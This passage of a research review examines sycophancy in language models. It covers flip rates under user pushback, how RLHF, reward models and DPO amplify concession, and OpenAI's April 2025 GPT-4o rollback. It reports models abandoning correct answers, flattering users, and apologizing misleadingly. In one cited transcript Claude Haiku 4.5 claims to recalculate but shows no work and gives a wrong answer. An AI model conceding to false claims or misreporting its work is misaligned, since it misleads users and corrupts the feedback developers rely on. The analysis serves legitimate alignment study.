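The top of the ranking is uncertain because Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong in only 78 trials, about 26 questions in three phrasings each. The wider of the two confidence intervals for its selectivity runs from 32 to 71 points. In the tests on small models, Nee and colleagues forced the reply to be a single letter, which rules out unreadable answers but gives the model no chance to work through the question again before deciding.

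Selectivity also leaves out pushback that names no answer, such as doubt or appeals to authority. GPT-4o-mini looks stubborn by the selectivity formula, but these vaguer objections often changed its answer. Its first answer was right in 79.1% of trials, but it was right both at the start and under all three kinds of pressure in only 29.8%. Wrong suggestions explain very little of that gap. For at least 58% of its correct first answers, doubt or appeals to authority must have either changed the answer or produced a reply that the scoring program couldn't read.

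### Doubt, authority or a named answer

For the three small models, Nee and colleagues report how much the flip rate differs between kinds of pressure. Combined with the figures above, those differences give the following flip rates:

| Model | Doubt | Claimed authority | Named wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 33.2% | 69.7% | 49.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 11.4% | 21.3% | 100% |

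A claim that an expert disagreed had no clear effect on Qwen3-4B, but it was the most damaging message for Gemma3-4B. The other two models changed their answers most often when the user named an alternative. Part of this effect may come from the alternative appearing in the text at all. Yao and colleagues placed the sentence "One of the listed options is B" before a question and measured how much it shifted the model from its own answer toward B. Its effect was at least half that of a professor's endorsement of B, and sometimes equal to it. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that handle both images and text, a plain statement also distorted the models' reasoning more often than an appeal to authority.

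In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the accusation from the answer that comes with it. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Tran then replayed each conversation with different user replies.

| User's reply | Right answers lost (of 119) | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 |
| Objects without naming an answer | 71 | 12 |
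| Names a wrong answer, without objecting | 77 | 1 |
| Objects and names a wrong answer | 30 | 0 |
| Names the right answer, without objecting | 10 | 57 |
| Objects and names the right answer | 15 | 65 |

After the bare objection, the model gave up 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. When the user named the right answer, the model corrected most of its errors, whether or not the user also objected. Most of the apparent losses in the last two rows are scoring artifacts. In other models and datasets, naming the right answer always led to at least four times as many corrections as asking again.

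Errors that remained after the question was repeated once were very persistent. When Tran kept asking the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had got wrong, the model had corrected two of them by the fifth turn. Starting a new chat corrected none, while supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. Across four models, a sentence retrieved from a reference text corrected 67–76% of such errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% if it didn't. These models evidently needed to be given the answer. A user who knows only that something is wrong can get them to abandon a wrong answer, but seldom to replace it with the right one.

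Tran's counts also show that a selectivity score measured with one phrasing of pushback doesn't carry over to another. When the user simply states an answer, Qwen2.5-7B switches to the right answer on 70% of its errors and to the wrong answer on 65% of the questions it had right, a selectivity of about 6 points. When the user adds an objection, the figures on the same questions are 80% and 25%, a selectivity of 55 points. It is unclear why the objection made the model more selective.

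### When the user only says "wrong"

Chemistry is a harder test because the model has to write out a molecule instead of choosing from a list. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the product of a reaction and tested it after each of three training stages. They sent a second message after every prediction, correct or not.

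When told by this message that it was wrong, the model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers and fixed about 6% of its wrong ones. When neutrally asked to review its answer, it abandoned only 3–6% of the correct ones. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower than with the neutral request after the first stage and 9.2 points lower after the last, even though the model was right less than half the time and so should have had more to gain than lose from reconsidering. A reaction has one recorded product and countless wrong ones, so a model that changes its answer without new information will usually give another wrong answer.

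The damage grew although none of the training rewarded agreement with users. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate a stronger model's explanations. In the other two, it trained on its own attempts, sorted by whether they reached the recorded product. Aneesh and colleagues hypothesize that the model never learned when to revise an answer because the explanations it learned from rarely contained a revision. This hypothesis is based on one model and one task.

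Other small models show the same imbalance. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models switched from right to wrong on 41.8% and 43.1% of the answers they first got right, and corrected 12.5% and 14.0% of their errors under the same pushback. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) found, in eight models from two families, that the two rates become about equal at 7 to 8 billion parameters. But the rates were far apart for Tran's Qwen model and the chemistry model, which are both that size, so the task must matter too. Results also depend on which responses researchers count. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model in the eight-model study, simple pushback caused more switches to a wrong answer than emotional pushback did. When the count also included cases where the model withdrew its answer without choosing another,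 emotional pushback had the larger effect, though that difference could be due to chance.

Repeated pushback lowers accuracy more than a single objection. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash by sending the same challenge nine times in a row. Accuracy on mathematics questions fell by up to about 5 points with "Are you sure?" and up to about 12 with "You are wrong." In a control with Gemini, repeating the question without a challenge changed accuracy by less than 3 points. Combining "You are wrong" with reworded versions of the question lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 80.4% to 50.0%, whereas GPT-4o lost only about 5 points on a different set of questions.

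He and colleagues describe this process as a Markov chain, a model in which each answer depends only on the one before. If the flip rate and the repair rate stay the same at every turn, accuracy approaches

*R* / (*R* + *F*),

no matter where it started. A model that starts above this level loses accuracy as the user persists, and one that starts below it gains. GPT-4.1-nano did gain about 2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which it began at about 10%. Random switching can produce such a gain without any better reasoning, because an answer that is almost certainly wrong has little to lose. *SPINE* (2026) extends this kind of test to 25 turns and writes each new challenge in response to the model's last reply, which is closer to how a determined user argues.

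### How firmly the model held its answer

An answer changes when the user's influence outweighs the model's initial preference for it. Yao and colleagues measured the two separately by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. If a model gives its own answer probability *p*(own) and the user's option *p*(user), its lead is

gap = log *p*(own) − log *p*(user).

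The push is the amount by which the user's message shrinks this gap, and the user's option can win only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to the right answer and 5% to the user's option. The gap is log 18, or about 2.9, so a push of 2 leaves the right answer ahead. At 60% and 30%, the gap is only 0.7, and the same push overturns the answer. A model with a low flip rate may therefore give the user's view plenty of weight but start with larger gaps. Large gaps also make its wrong answers harder to correct.

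The researchers tested 13 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) from five lineages of open models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Base models, which have had only pretraining, already shifted toward a claim that appeared in the question. They also gave a professor more weight than a source with a reputation for getting things wrong. Later training made the models much firmer, increasing the typical lead by a factor of 2 to 20.

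When challenged in conversation with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, and they almost never abandoned the firmest fifth. Every model with later training abandoned correct answers more often than its own base model, even at equal firmness. The released models gave up more than half of their least firm answers and 6–52% of their firmest. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In one lineage, Tülu 3, later training on preference pairs reduced it.

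When the user named an alternative, these models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, and for most of them, firmer answers were no longer much less likely to change. OLMo 2 changed every one of its firmest answers. Qwen2.5 was the exception, changing nearly all of its weakly held answers but only about a quarter of its firmest. When switching depends on firmness in this way, it gives some information about how doubtful the original answer was, which OLMo 2's switching does not.

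Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, seem to contradict part of this. They applied SycEval to three lineages and found that base models abandoned right answers most often:

| Lineage | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
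| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Both studies include Tülu 3 and the Llama 3.1 model it started from, so the choice of models can't be the whole explanation. But the tests differ a great deal. Yang and colleagues let the models write freely and had GPT-5.5 compose rebuttals with arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues sent one short objection and read a single-letter answer. A base model continues whatever text it receives, and when that text includes a citation against an answer, a concession may well come next. Neither group found that preference training creates the behavior from nothing, although there are good reasons to expect training on human approval to reward agreement.

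### Frontier models in 2026

Most of these results come from small or superseded models. The best evidence on recent models comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). Huang and Zhang tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They replayed each conversation up to the model's answer, added one line of pushback and asked again. They also ran a control replay without that line, to subtract the changes that occur whenever a model answers twice. In the control, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on harder arithmetic problems.

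Most of the test used short moral stories, where the model had to call an action wrong or acceptable. The user either stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently or mildly disputed the answer without giving a verdict. Pushback produced these extra changes, in percentage points:

| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
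| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5's verdicts did not shift appreciably, even on stories where they varied from one attempt to the next. Across the models, how easily a model yielded to a stated opinion was almost unrelated to how easily it yielded to a dispute, which complicates claims of general progress. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as markedly improved over Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang's results suggest that Sonnet 5 yields less than Sonnet 4.6 to disputes but more to stated opinions. Moral verdicts have no answer key, so these figures measure how easily a model changes its verdict, not whether it changes in the right direction.

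Six of the models also did an arithmetic task in which they tracked two counters through a series of steps and decided whether one ended above or below a threshold. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who states the opposite view corrects the model when it is wrong and misleads it when it is right. The rate at which a model changes its wrong answers minus the rate at which it changes its correct ones is therefore close to selectivity. This difference was +51 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −17 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which changed a larger share of its correct answers than of its wrong ones after pushback.

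Pushback prompted Sonnet 4.6 to check its answer. It showed its calculations in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70–91% under most of the polite challenges, and when it recalculated it was usually right. Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without showing any calculation. In another experiment, Huang and Zhang put a full correct derivation in Sonnet's first answer, and Sonnet kept that answer much more often than when only the result appeared. A derivation with an error also made Sonnet somewhat more likely to keep a wrong answer.

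The models could probably do better than these results, since nine of the eleven ran with little or no reasoning before the answer. Recent models also varied widely in other tests. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged seven frontier models with counterarguments and found substantial differences in how often they abandoned correct answers, even where their accuracy was similar. Alnasser and colleagues challenged 14 models on facts, explanations and advice. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in 0.8% of replies, compared with 40% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Those rates cover all three kinds of task, so they are not flip rates, but about 96% of the factual answers were initially correct.

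### What the chat log shows afterwards

A developer who finds a complaint followed by a different answer may take the change for a successful repair. Whether it is one depends on the model as well as on the user. If the user names an answer, the odds that a change between right and wrong was an improvement are

(valid corrections / mistaken corrections) × (*U* / *F*).

Huang's WildChat data gave a rough estimate that 70% of pushback is mistaken. Take 1,000 corrections with that share of mistakes, and suppose that models respond to them as they did in Nee and colleagues' test:

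| Model | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Share of these changes that are repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 240 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 95 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 333 | 299 | 47% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| Gemma3-4B | 349 | 107 | 24% |

SmolLM3-3B always adopts the user's correction, so the share of its changes between right and wrong that are repairs equals the share of users who were right. Its second answers only record the users' opinions. GPT-4o rejects most bad corrections, so its second answers are more reliable than the corrections themselves. This reliability depends on the ratio *U*/*F*, so GPT-4o-mini leaves a cleaner record than Claude 3.5 Haiku despite its much lower selectivity, though it also leaves far fewer repairs to learn from. The record can be much worse after bare objections. With the chemistry model's rates and the same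 70% of mistakes, only 7–11% of the changes between right and wrong would be repairs.

This undermines Don-Yehiya and colleagues' suggestion that developers treat a chatbot's second attempt as better than its first. At Claude 3.5 Haiku's rates, slightly more than half of the resulting preference pairs with exactly one right answer would rank the wrong answer higher. Real conversations are messier than multiple-choice tests and the 70% figure is uncertain, but the calculation shows that developers can't judge such pairs without knowing how the model that produced them reacts to pushback.

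An apology doesn't reliably show that a model has changed its answer. In the test by Alnasser and colleagues, models apologized in 33% of their replies, and 59% of those apologies came with an unchanged claim. The apology rate rose from 22.5% to 42.4% as the challenges grew harsher. A detector that looks for "I apologize for the mistake" will therefore flag many cases in which the model kept its claim. When the answer does change, the wording can be just as misleading. In one of Huang and Zhang's transcripts, Claude Haiku 4.5 had worked through 54 rounds of a calculation and reached the correct side of the threshold. After the user disagreed, the model said it would recalculate, but it showed no calculation and gave a new value that was wrong.

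## What does a model learn when pushback counts against its answer?

That depends on which part of the conversation becomes the training example. Take again the user who asks how many days February had in 1900. The chatbot correctly answers 28, the user replies "That's wrong", the chatbot apologizes and switches to 29, and the user says "Thanks." A developer can turn this exchange into a training label in three ways:

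| Label | What the model sees before replying | What training favors | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer 28 gets a low score | The question | Anything but 28 | A false fact |
| The two answers form a preference pair, with 29 marked better | The question | 29 over 28 | A false fact |
| The apology gets a high score because of the "Thanks" | The question, the answer 28 and the complaint | Apologizing and switching | Conceding in general |

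The low score and the preference pair leave the complaint out of the model's input, so the model learns something false about February 1900, and perhaps about other century years, but nothing directly about how to respond to an objection. The praised apology includes the objection in the input and rewards the model for giving in. A thousand such examples may have no fact in common, so the model mainly learns to concede.

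WildReward, the reward model that Peng and colleagues trained on WildChat, uses both kinds of score. A judge model labels each follow-up turn by how satisfied the user seems. Its instructions give "This is wrong." as an example of the lowest level and "Thanks, this solves it." as an example of the highest. WildReward then learns to predict the label from the conversation up to and including the chatbot's reply. An answer of 28 that drew the complaint would get a 1, and the apology that drew the thanks would get a 4. Peng and colleagues note that other projects rewrite the answers that drew complaints and use DPO to train on pairs of original and rewritten answers.

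A preference pair can also teach the model to concede if the developer includes the complaint in the prompt. Training then compares a reply that keeps 28 with one that switches to 29, and the model learns to prefer switching after a complaint.

More data helps keep a model from learning false facts, except where a misconception is common. It doesn't keep the model from learning to give in to users who are wrong. A user who wrongly believes the answer is 29 will be pleased if the model gives in and annoyed if it doesn't, so labels from such users all favor giving in, however many a developer collects.

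Users seldom praise any answer, so thanks for an apology must be rare, but a model can also learn to concede from low scores. If the chatbot stands by 28 and the user objects again, the second objection lowers the score for standing by the answer. Peng and colleagues also relabeled about 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user expressed satisfaction within two turns on a similar topic. They checked 20 of these cases and found that 90% supported the assumption behind the relabeling. Still, the rule could credit a concession that the user never praised if a later answer pleased the user.

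Scoring a first answer lower when the user pushes back can also teach a model not to contradict people. In Huang's WildChat data, users objected more often when the model correctly challenged a claim than when it wrongly endorsed one. A reward model trained to predict pushback from such data could therefore learn to score a false endorsement above a true correction.

### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

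Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. (RLHF is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They start with a base model that gives reply *y* to conversation *x* with probability π_base(*y* | *x*). The conversation can include pushback. Training looks for new probabilities that earn a high average reward without moving too far from the base model, and a parameter β sets how strongly the reward counts against that distance. The best solution is the tilted policy:

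π_β(*y* | *x*) = π_base(*y* | *x*) · e^(β*r*(*x*, *y*)) / *Z*

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward, and *Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over the base model's replies, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward, so a reply with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability.

The covariance theorem says how much any behavior changes as a result. Let *g* be 1 if a reply concedes and 0 if it doesn't. Then

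change in the concession rate = Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*,

where the covariance is taken over the base model's replies. It is positive if concessions tend to have a higher value of e^(β*r*) than other replies. If the base model concedes at rate *q*, the formula becomes

change = *q*(1 − *q*) · (*M*_concede − *M*_hold) / *Z*,

where *M*_concede and *M*_hold are the averages of e^(β*r*) among replies that concede and replies that don't. When optimization is weak, the direction depends only on the average rewards. If agreeing with a false belief earns more on average than correcting it, training makes agreement more frequent.

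Suppose a model concedes 20% of the time when a user wrongly objects, and every concession scores 1 point more than every other reply. The odds of conceding start at 1 to 4, and training at strength β multiplies them by e^β. At strength 1 they become 0.68 to 1, a concession rate of about 40%. At strength 2 the rate is about 65%. A small, consistent bonus for conceding is enough to cause this, even if the reward model doesn't assign a high score to any particular falsehood.

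A model that is sure of its answer shifts less, because *q*(1 − *q*) is close to zero when it almost never concedes. In practice, reinforcement learning rewards replies that the model has actually written, and such a model writes few concessions to reward. The same calculation with lower starting rates gives:

| Concession rate before training | At strength 1 | At strength 2 | At strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
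| 20% | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 13% |

Shapira and colleagues write that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. That holds for moderate training, but the odds of conceding grow by the same factor in every row, so with enough optimization a confident model will concede often too. The model must also stay confident after the user objects, because the relevant rate is how often it concedes at that point. A model may give 28 with near certainty at first and still concede often once the user complains.

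With strong optimization, average rewards can be misleading, because e^(β*r*) gives great weight to a few replies with very high scores. Suppose again that concessions score 1 and the model starts out conceding 20% of the time. Of the other replies, nine tenths score 0 and one tenth, perhaps those with an especially clear explanation, score 3. Concessions still have the higher average, 1 against 0.3. At strength 0.5 the concession rate rises to about 23%, but at strength 2 it falls to about 4%, because the replies that score 3 receive most of the weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible. A few concessions with extreme scores could also reverse the effect of a reward that favors correction on average.

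The same tendency appears without any training if a developer has the model write several replies and shows the user the one with the highest reward. If every concession outscores every other reply, the user sees a concession whenever at least one of the replies concedes. A model that concedes in 20% of its replies would then show the user a concession in 59% of cases with four replies, and in 83% with eight.

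### Why a reward model might favor agreement

In this analysis, the preference for agreement comes from the labelers who compare replies. Only comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it can create a reward gap between the two groups. Shapira and colleagues define the labelers' bias as the average of log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) over these pairs, where *P* is the probability that a labeler prefers the agreeing reply. If labelers' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data, the average reward gap equals this bias. The gap of 1 in the example above would arise if labelers preferred the concession 73% of the time. If they preferred the correction 73% of the time, the gap would be −1, and training at strength 1 would lower the concession rate from 20% to about 8%.

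Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn less average reward, because the logarithm gives decisive defeats more weight than narrow wins. If nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of comparisons but earns slightly less reward on average. When choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, agreement is guaranteed to earn more only if the bias is larger than the reward model's error.

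Labelers might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and choose the reply they believe. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the replies, because that person's misconception then affects both the prompt and the labels. Pushback is an extreme case, because the labeler is always the person whose belief is in dispute. The conjecture is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it.

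Some relevant evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a judge model to grade how strongly replies validated the user's claims in three sets of human comparisons. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people comparing replies on a public website. HH-RLHF used crowdworkers, who chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

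| Claims in the user's message | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three sets. Much of the preference is appropriate, since people should prefer a reply that confirms a true claim. The bottom row fits the conjecture, because the strongest preference for agreement with invalid claims comes from the website where people vote on their own conversations. But the sets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who did the labeling. It also covers claims in general, not objections to an earlier answer.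 Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding agreement with true claims may still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. Even valid complaints could therefore teach a model to give in, unless the training data also includes cases where it should hold firm.

Replacing human labelers with a model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, a Google model that had to follow written principles that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

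### How often existing reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues added either a user's false belief or "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to trivia and other factual questions. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, slightly more often when the user asked "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer.

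On the other 60–70%, the reward favored correction, so further training should make the model firmer on those prompts. How the overall concession rate changes depends on the size of the gaps and how often the model already concedes on each kind of prompt. The replies are also somewhat artificial, since the model wrote them under instructions to agree or correct.

The researchers then picked the highest-scoring of several replies from another model. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward had favored it and rarer on the others. That pattern is nearly guaranteed, because picking the highest score favors whatever tends to score highest, but the experiment also showed that a reward gap measured on one model's replies carried over to another's. A checkpoint that had gone through reinforcement learning also agreed with false beliefs more often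 than its predecessor, although this single comparison can't show that the reward gap was the cause.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether a user's suggestion could change which answer a reward model scores highest. They kept only questions where the model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion, then added a right or wrong suggestion to those questions.

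| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |

These models had already identified the right answer, so lack of knowledge can't explain the errors in the middle column. Even the most resistant model preferred the user's wrong answer on almost a quarter of the questions. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard ranking of reward models when Fein and colleagues wrote, preferred the wrong answer on nearly a third. DeBERTa's result looks less like deference than confusion, since even a right suggestion made it misjudge many questions it had scored correctly. The suggestions came with the question, so the rates may differ when a user objects to an earlier answer.

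Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the reward models directly. They looked for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates agreement from disagreement, and subtracted it. The same method worked for several simpler biases, such as a preference for answers of a certain length. For sycophancy, reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused some other loss. The reward models evidently don't represent the fact that a user suggested an answer separately from useful evidence that the answer is right.

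A chatbot can also score worse for admitting some doubt while standing by a right answer. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, because they often scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher. Training on such scores would discourage replies like "I think it's 28, but let me check", which is a sensible response to an objection.

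### Complaints about justified refusals

WildReward comes closest to directly testing how mistaken complaints affect a reward model. Users often complain when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, even if the refusal is right. Peng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b whether the chatbot had refused and whether the request was harmful, and treated the complaint as unjustified if both were true. This check corrected about 572 of some 186,000 labels, or 0.3%.

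To measure the effect, the researchers retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward without the check. In each test, the reward model had to score the better of two replies higher.

| Type of test | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |
| General chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 74.6% |
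| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% |

Random scoring would get about 50%, but without the check, the reward model preferred the harmful reply in more than 70% of the tests where refusing was right. It had learned to give refusals low scores. This helped on harmless requests, where accuracy was 25 points higher than with the check. Users are right to complain about needless refusals, and the check made the reward model score refusals somewhat too high. But averaged over the two types of test, accuracy was about 81% with the check and 63% without it.

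Just 572 labels probably had such a large effect because refusals look alike, and a reward model can easily recognize phrases like "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Few users thank a chatbot for refusing, so these labels may have been a large share of everything the data contained about justified refusals, though Peng and colleagues don't report the total. Keeping the refusal check but dropping the step that relabeled neutral cases as positive lowered accuracy on justified refusals to 68.3%. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

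These were refusals, not factual answers, and Peng and colleagues had no similar step for correcting mistaken factual complaints in the training data. For a separate evaluation set, they reviewed about 1,000 cases by hand and removed complaints that reflected personal preference rather than a poor answer. Mistaken complaints about facts would probably do less damage per label, because right answers about leap years, planets and chemistry share no wording that a reward model could learn to penalize. But concessions are as uniform as refusals. "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" can follow a complaint about anything, so a few hundred labels that reward it might have a similarly broad effect, though no one has tested this on WildReward.

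Even with factual complaints left in the data, the larger reward model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can recognize correct answers despite differences in style. The best of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison scored 62.8%. With the amount of data held constant, reward models also did better when the labels came from ten times as many users. Scattered mistakes may cancel out across more users, but the improvement could also come from their more varied questions.

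Peng and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with WildReward, which scored the model's new answers during training. They built preference pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 83.6% to 87.9%, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. When they used ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, instead, the average rose to 60.4. None of these benchmarks includes a user challenging a correct answer, so a model could improve on all of them and still become more willing to concede.

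### Conceding without complaints in the data

A model can also learn to concede from data that contains almost no pushback. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, a model whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They asked each version 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then challenged the answer with 11 different messages, none of which named an alternative. The flip rate was 12% after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after training on preference pairs with DPO.

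Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs came from conversations with more than one exchange, and only 11 pairs involved a factual correction by the user. In those 11, both replies complied with the user, and the preferred one was better written. Blank and colleagues therefore looked at the models that wrote the replies. In half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred reply and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. When challenged in the same way, Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its right answers and Qwen3-0.6B abandoned 0.6%.

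DPO trains a model toward the preferred replies and away from the rejected ones, so it can exaggerate any consistent difference between them. Training on this half of the data alone produced a flip rate of more than a third, well above that of either Qwen model. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the smaller model's replies were preferred, the flip rate fell to 0.6%. The swap also cut accuracy on the full set of questions from about 58% to 39%, partly because the model often gave no readable answer. Training the model only to imitate the preferred replies, without using the rejected ones, raised the flip rate only to 21%.

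Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models and found that the ratio of the two models' flip rates predicted the trained model's flip rate fairly well (R² = 0.76, where 1 is a perfect fit). In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model concedes more, and training toward its replies raised the flip rate to 17.9%, compared with 11.9% when its replies were the rejected ones. So the effect doesn't depend only on which model is more capable. Some pairs fit poorly. Two Llama models with flip rates of 26% and 24% produced a trained model at 22%, while a pair at 45% and 26% produced one at only 14%.

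A general preference for agreement doesn't explain the increase. When a judge model compared the two replies in each pair, the preferred replies agreed with the user no more often than the rejected ones. When only one reply in a pair endorsed a premise, that reply was preferred 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% if it was false. This counts against labeler bias as the source in this case, but it doesn't refute the covariance theorem, which concerns the reward for conceding, whatever its origin. DPO may have created such a reward indirectly.

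The researchers also could not find a small set of harmful examples. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most closely tied to the behavior barely changed the flip rate. Changing which models wrote the replies made a larger difference. In the other half of OLMo 3's data, GPT-4.1 had picked the better and worse replies from a pool of 23 models, and training on that half alone gave a flip rate of 21%. Tülu 3, whose developers also used a pool of models, flipped slightly less often after preference training.

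The increase in OLMo 3 appeared only when the user objected without suggesting an answer. When the user proposed a wrong option, the model switched 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% afterwards. The test used only questions that the models got right, so it can't show whether they became more willing to accept valid corrections. The student models in these experiments all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

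Given the study's results, a developer who trains a model on a mixture of complaints and ordinary preference pairs can't assume the complaints are the reason if the model then concedes more. To find out, the developer would have to train another copy on the same mixture without the complaints and compare the two.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback pushing a deployed model toward sycophancy involved thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, not follow-up turns. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had noticed the problem and changed the model's system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version,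 a process that took about 24 hours.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favors agreeable replies. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

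This explanation fits the theory, in which the direction of change depends on the total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores agreeing with a false belief half a point below correcting it, while the thumbs ratings score agreeing a full point above. If the thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, agreeing still scores 0.2 points lower than correcting. At 40%, it scores 0.1 points higher, so training encourages it. The same feedback signal can therefore be useful at one weight and harmful at a higher one.

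OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the thumbs ratings and kept the other changes, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed. The reported behavior also included more than abandoning correct answers, and the company did not report how often the model changed its answers after pushback.

OpenAI's testing before release relied partly on the same kind of signal it had used in training. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and the automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. A developer who trains on pushback could make the same mistake by measuring success as a drop in complaints, since a model that always concedes would also draw fewer complaints.

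## What happens when a model learns from its own reaction to the pushback?

A developer can also train on pushback without first turning it into a score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) compares the probability a model assigns to its answer before and after seeing the user's reply. If the reply makes the answer much less probable, training makes the model less likely to write it again. The method needs no reward model, judge model or preference pairs, so the size of each update depends on how much the reply changes the model's own probabilities.

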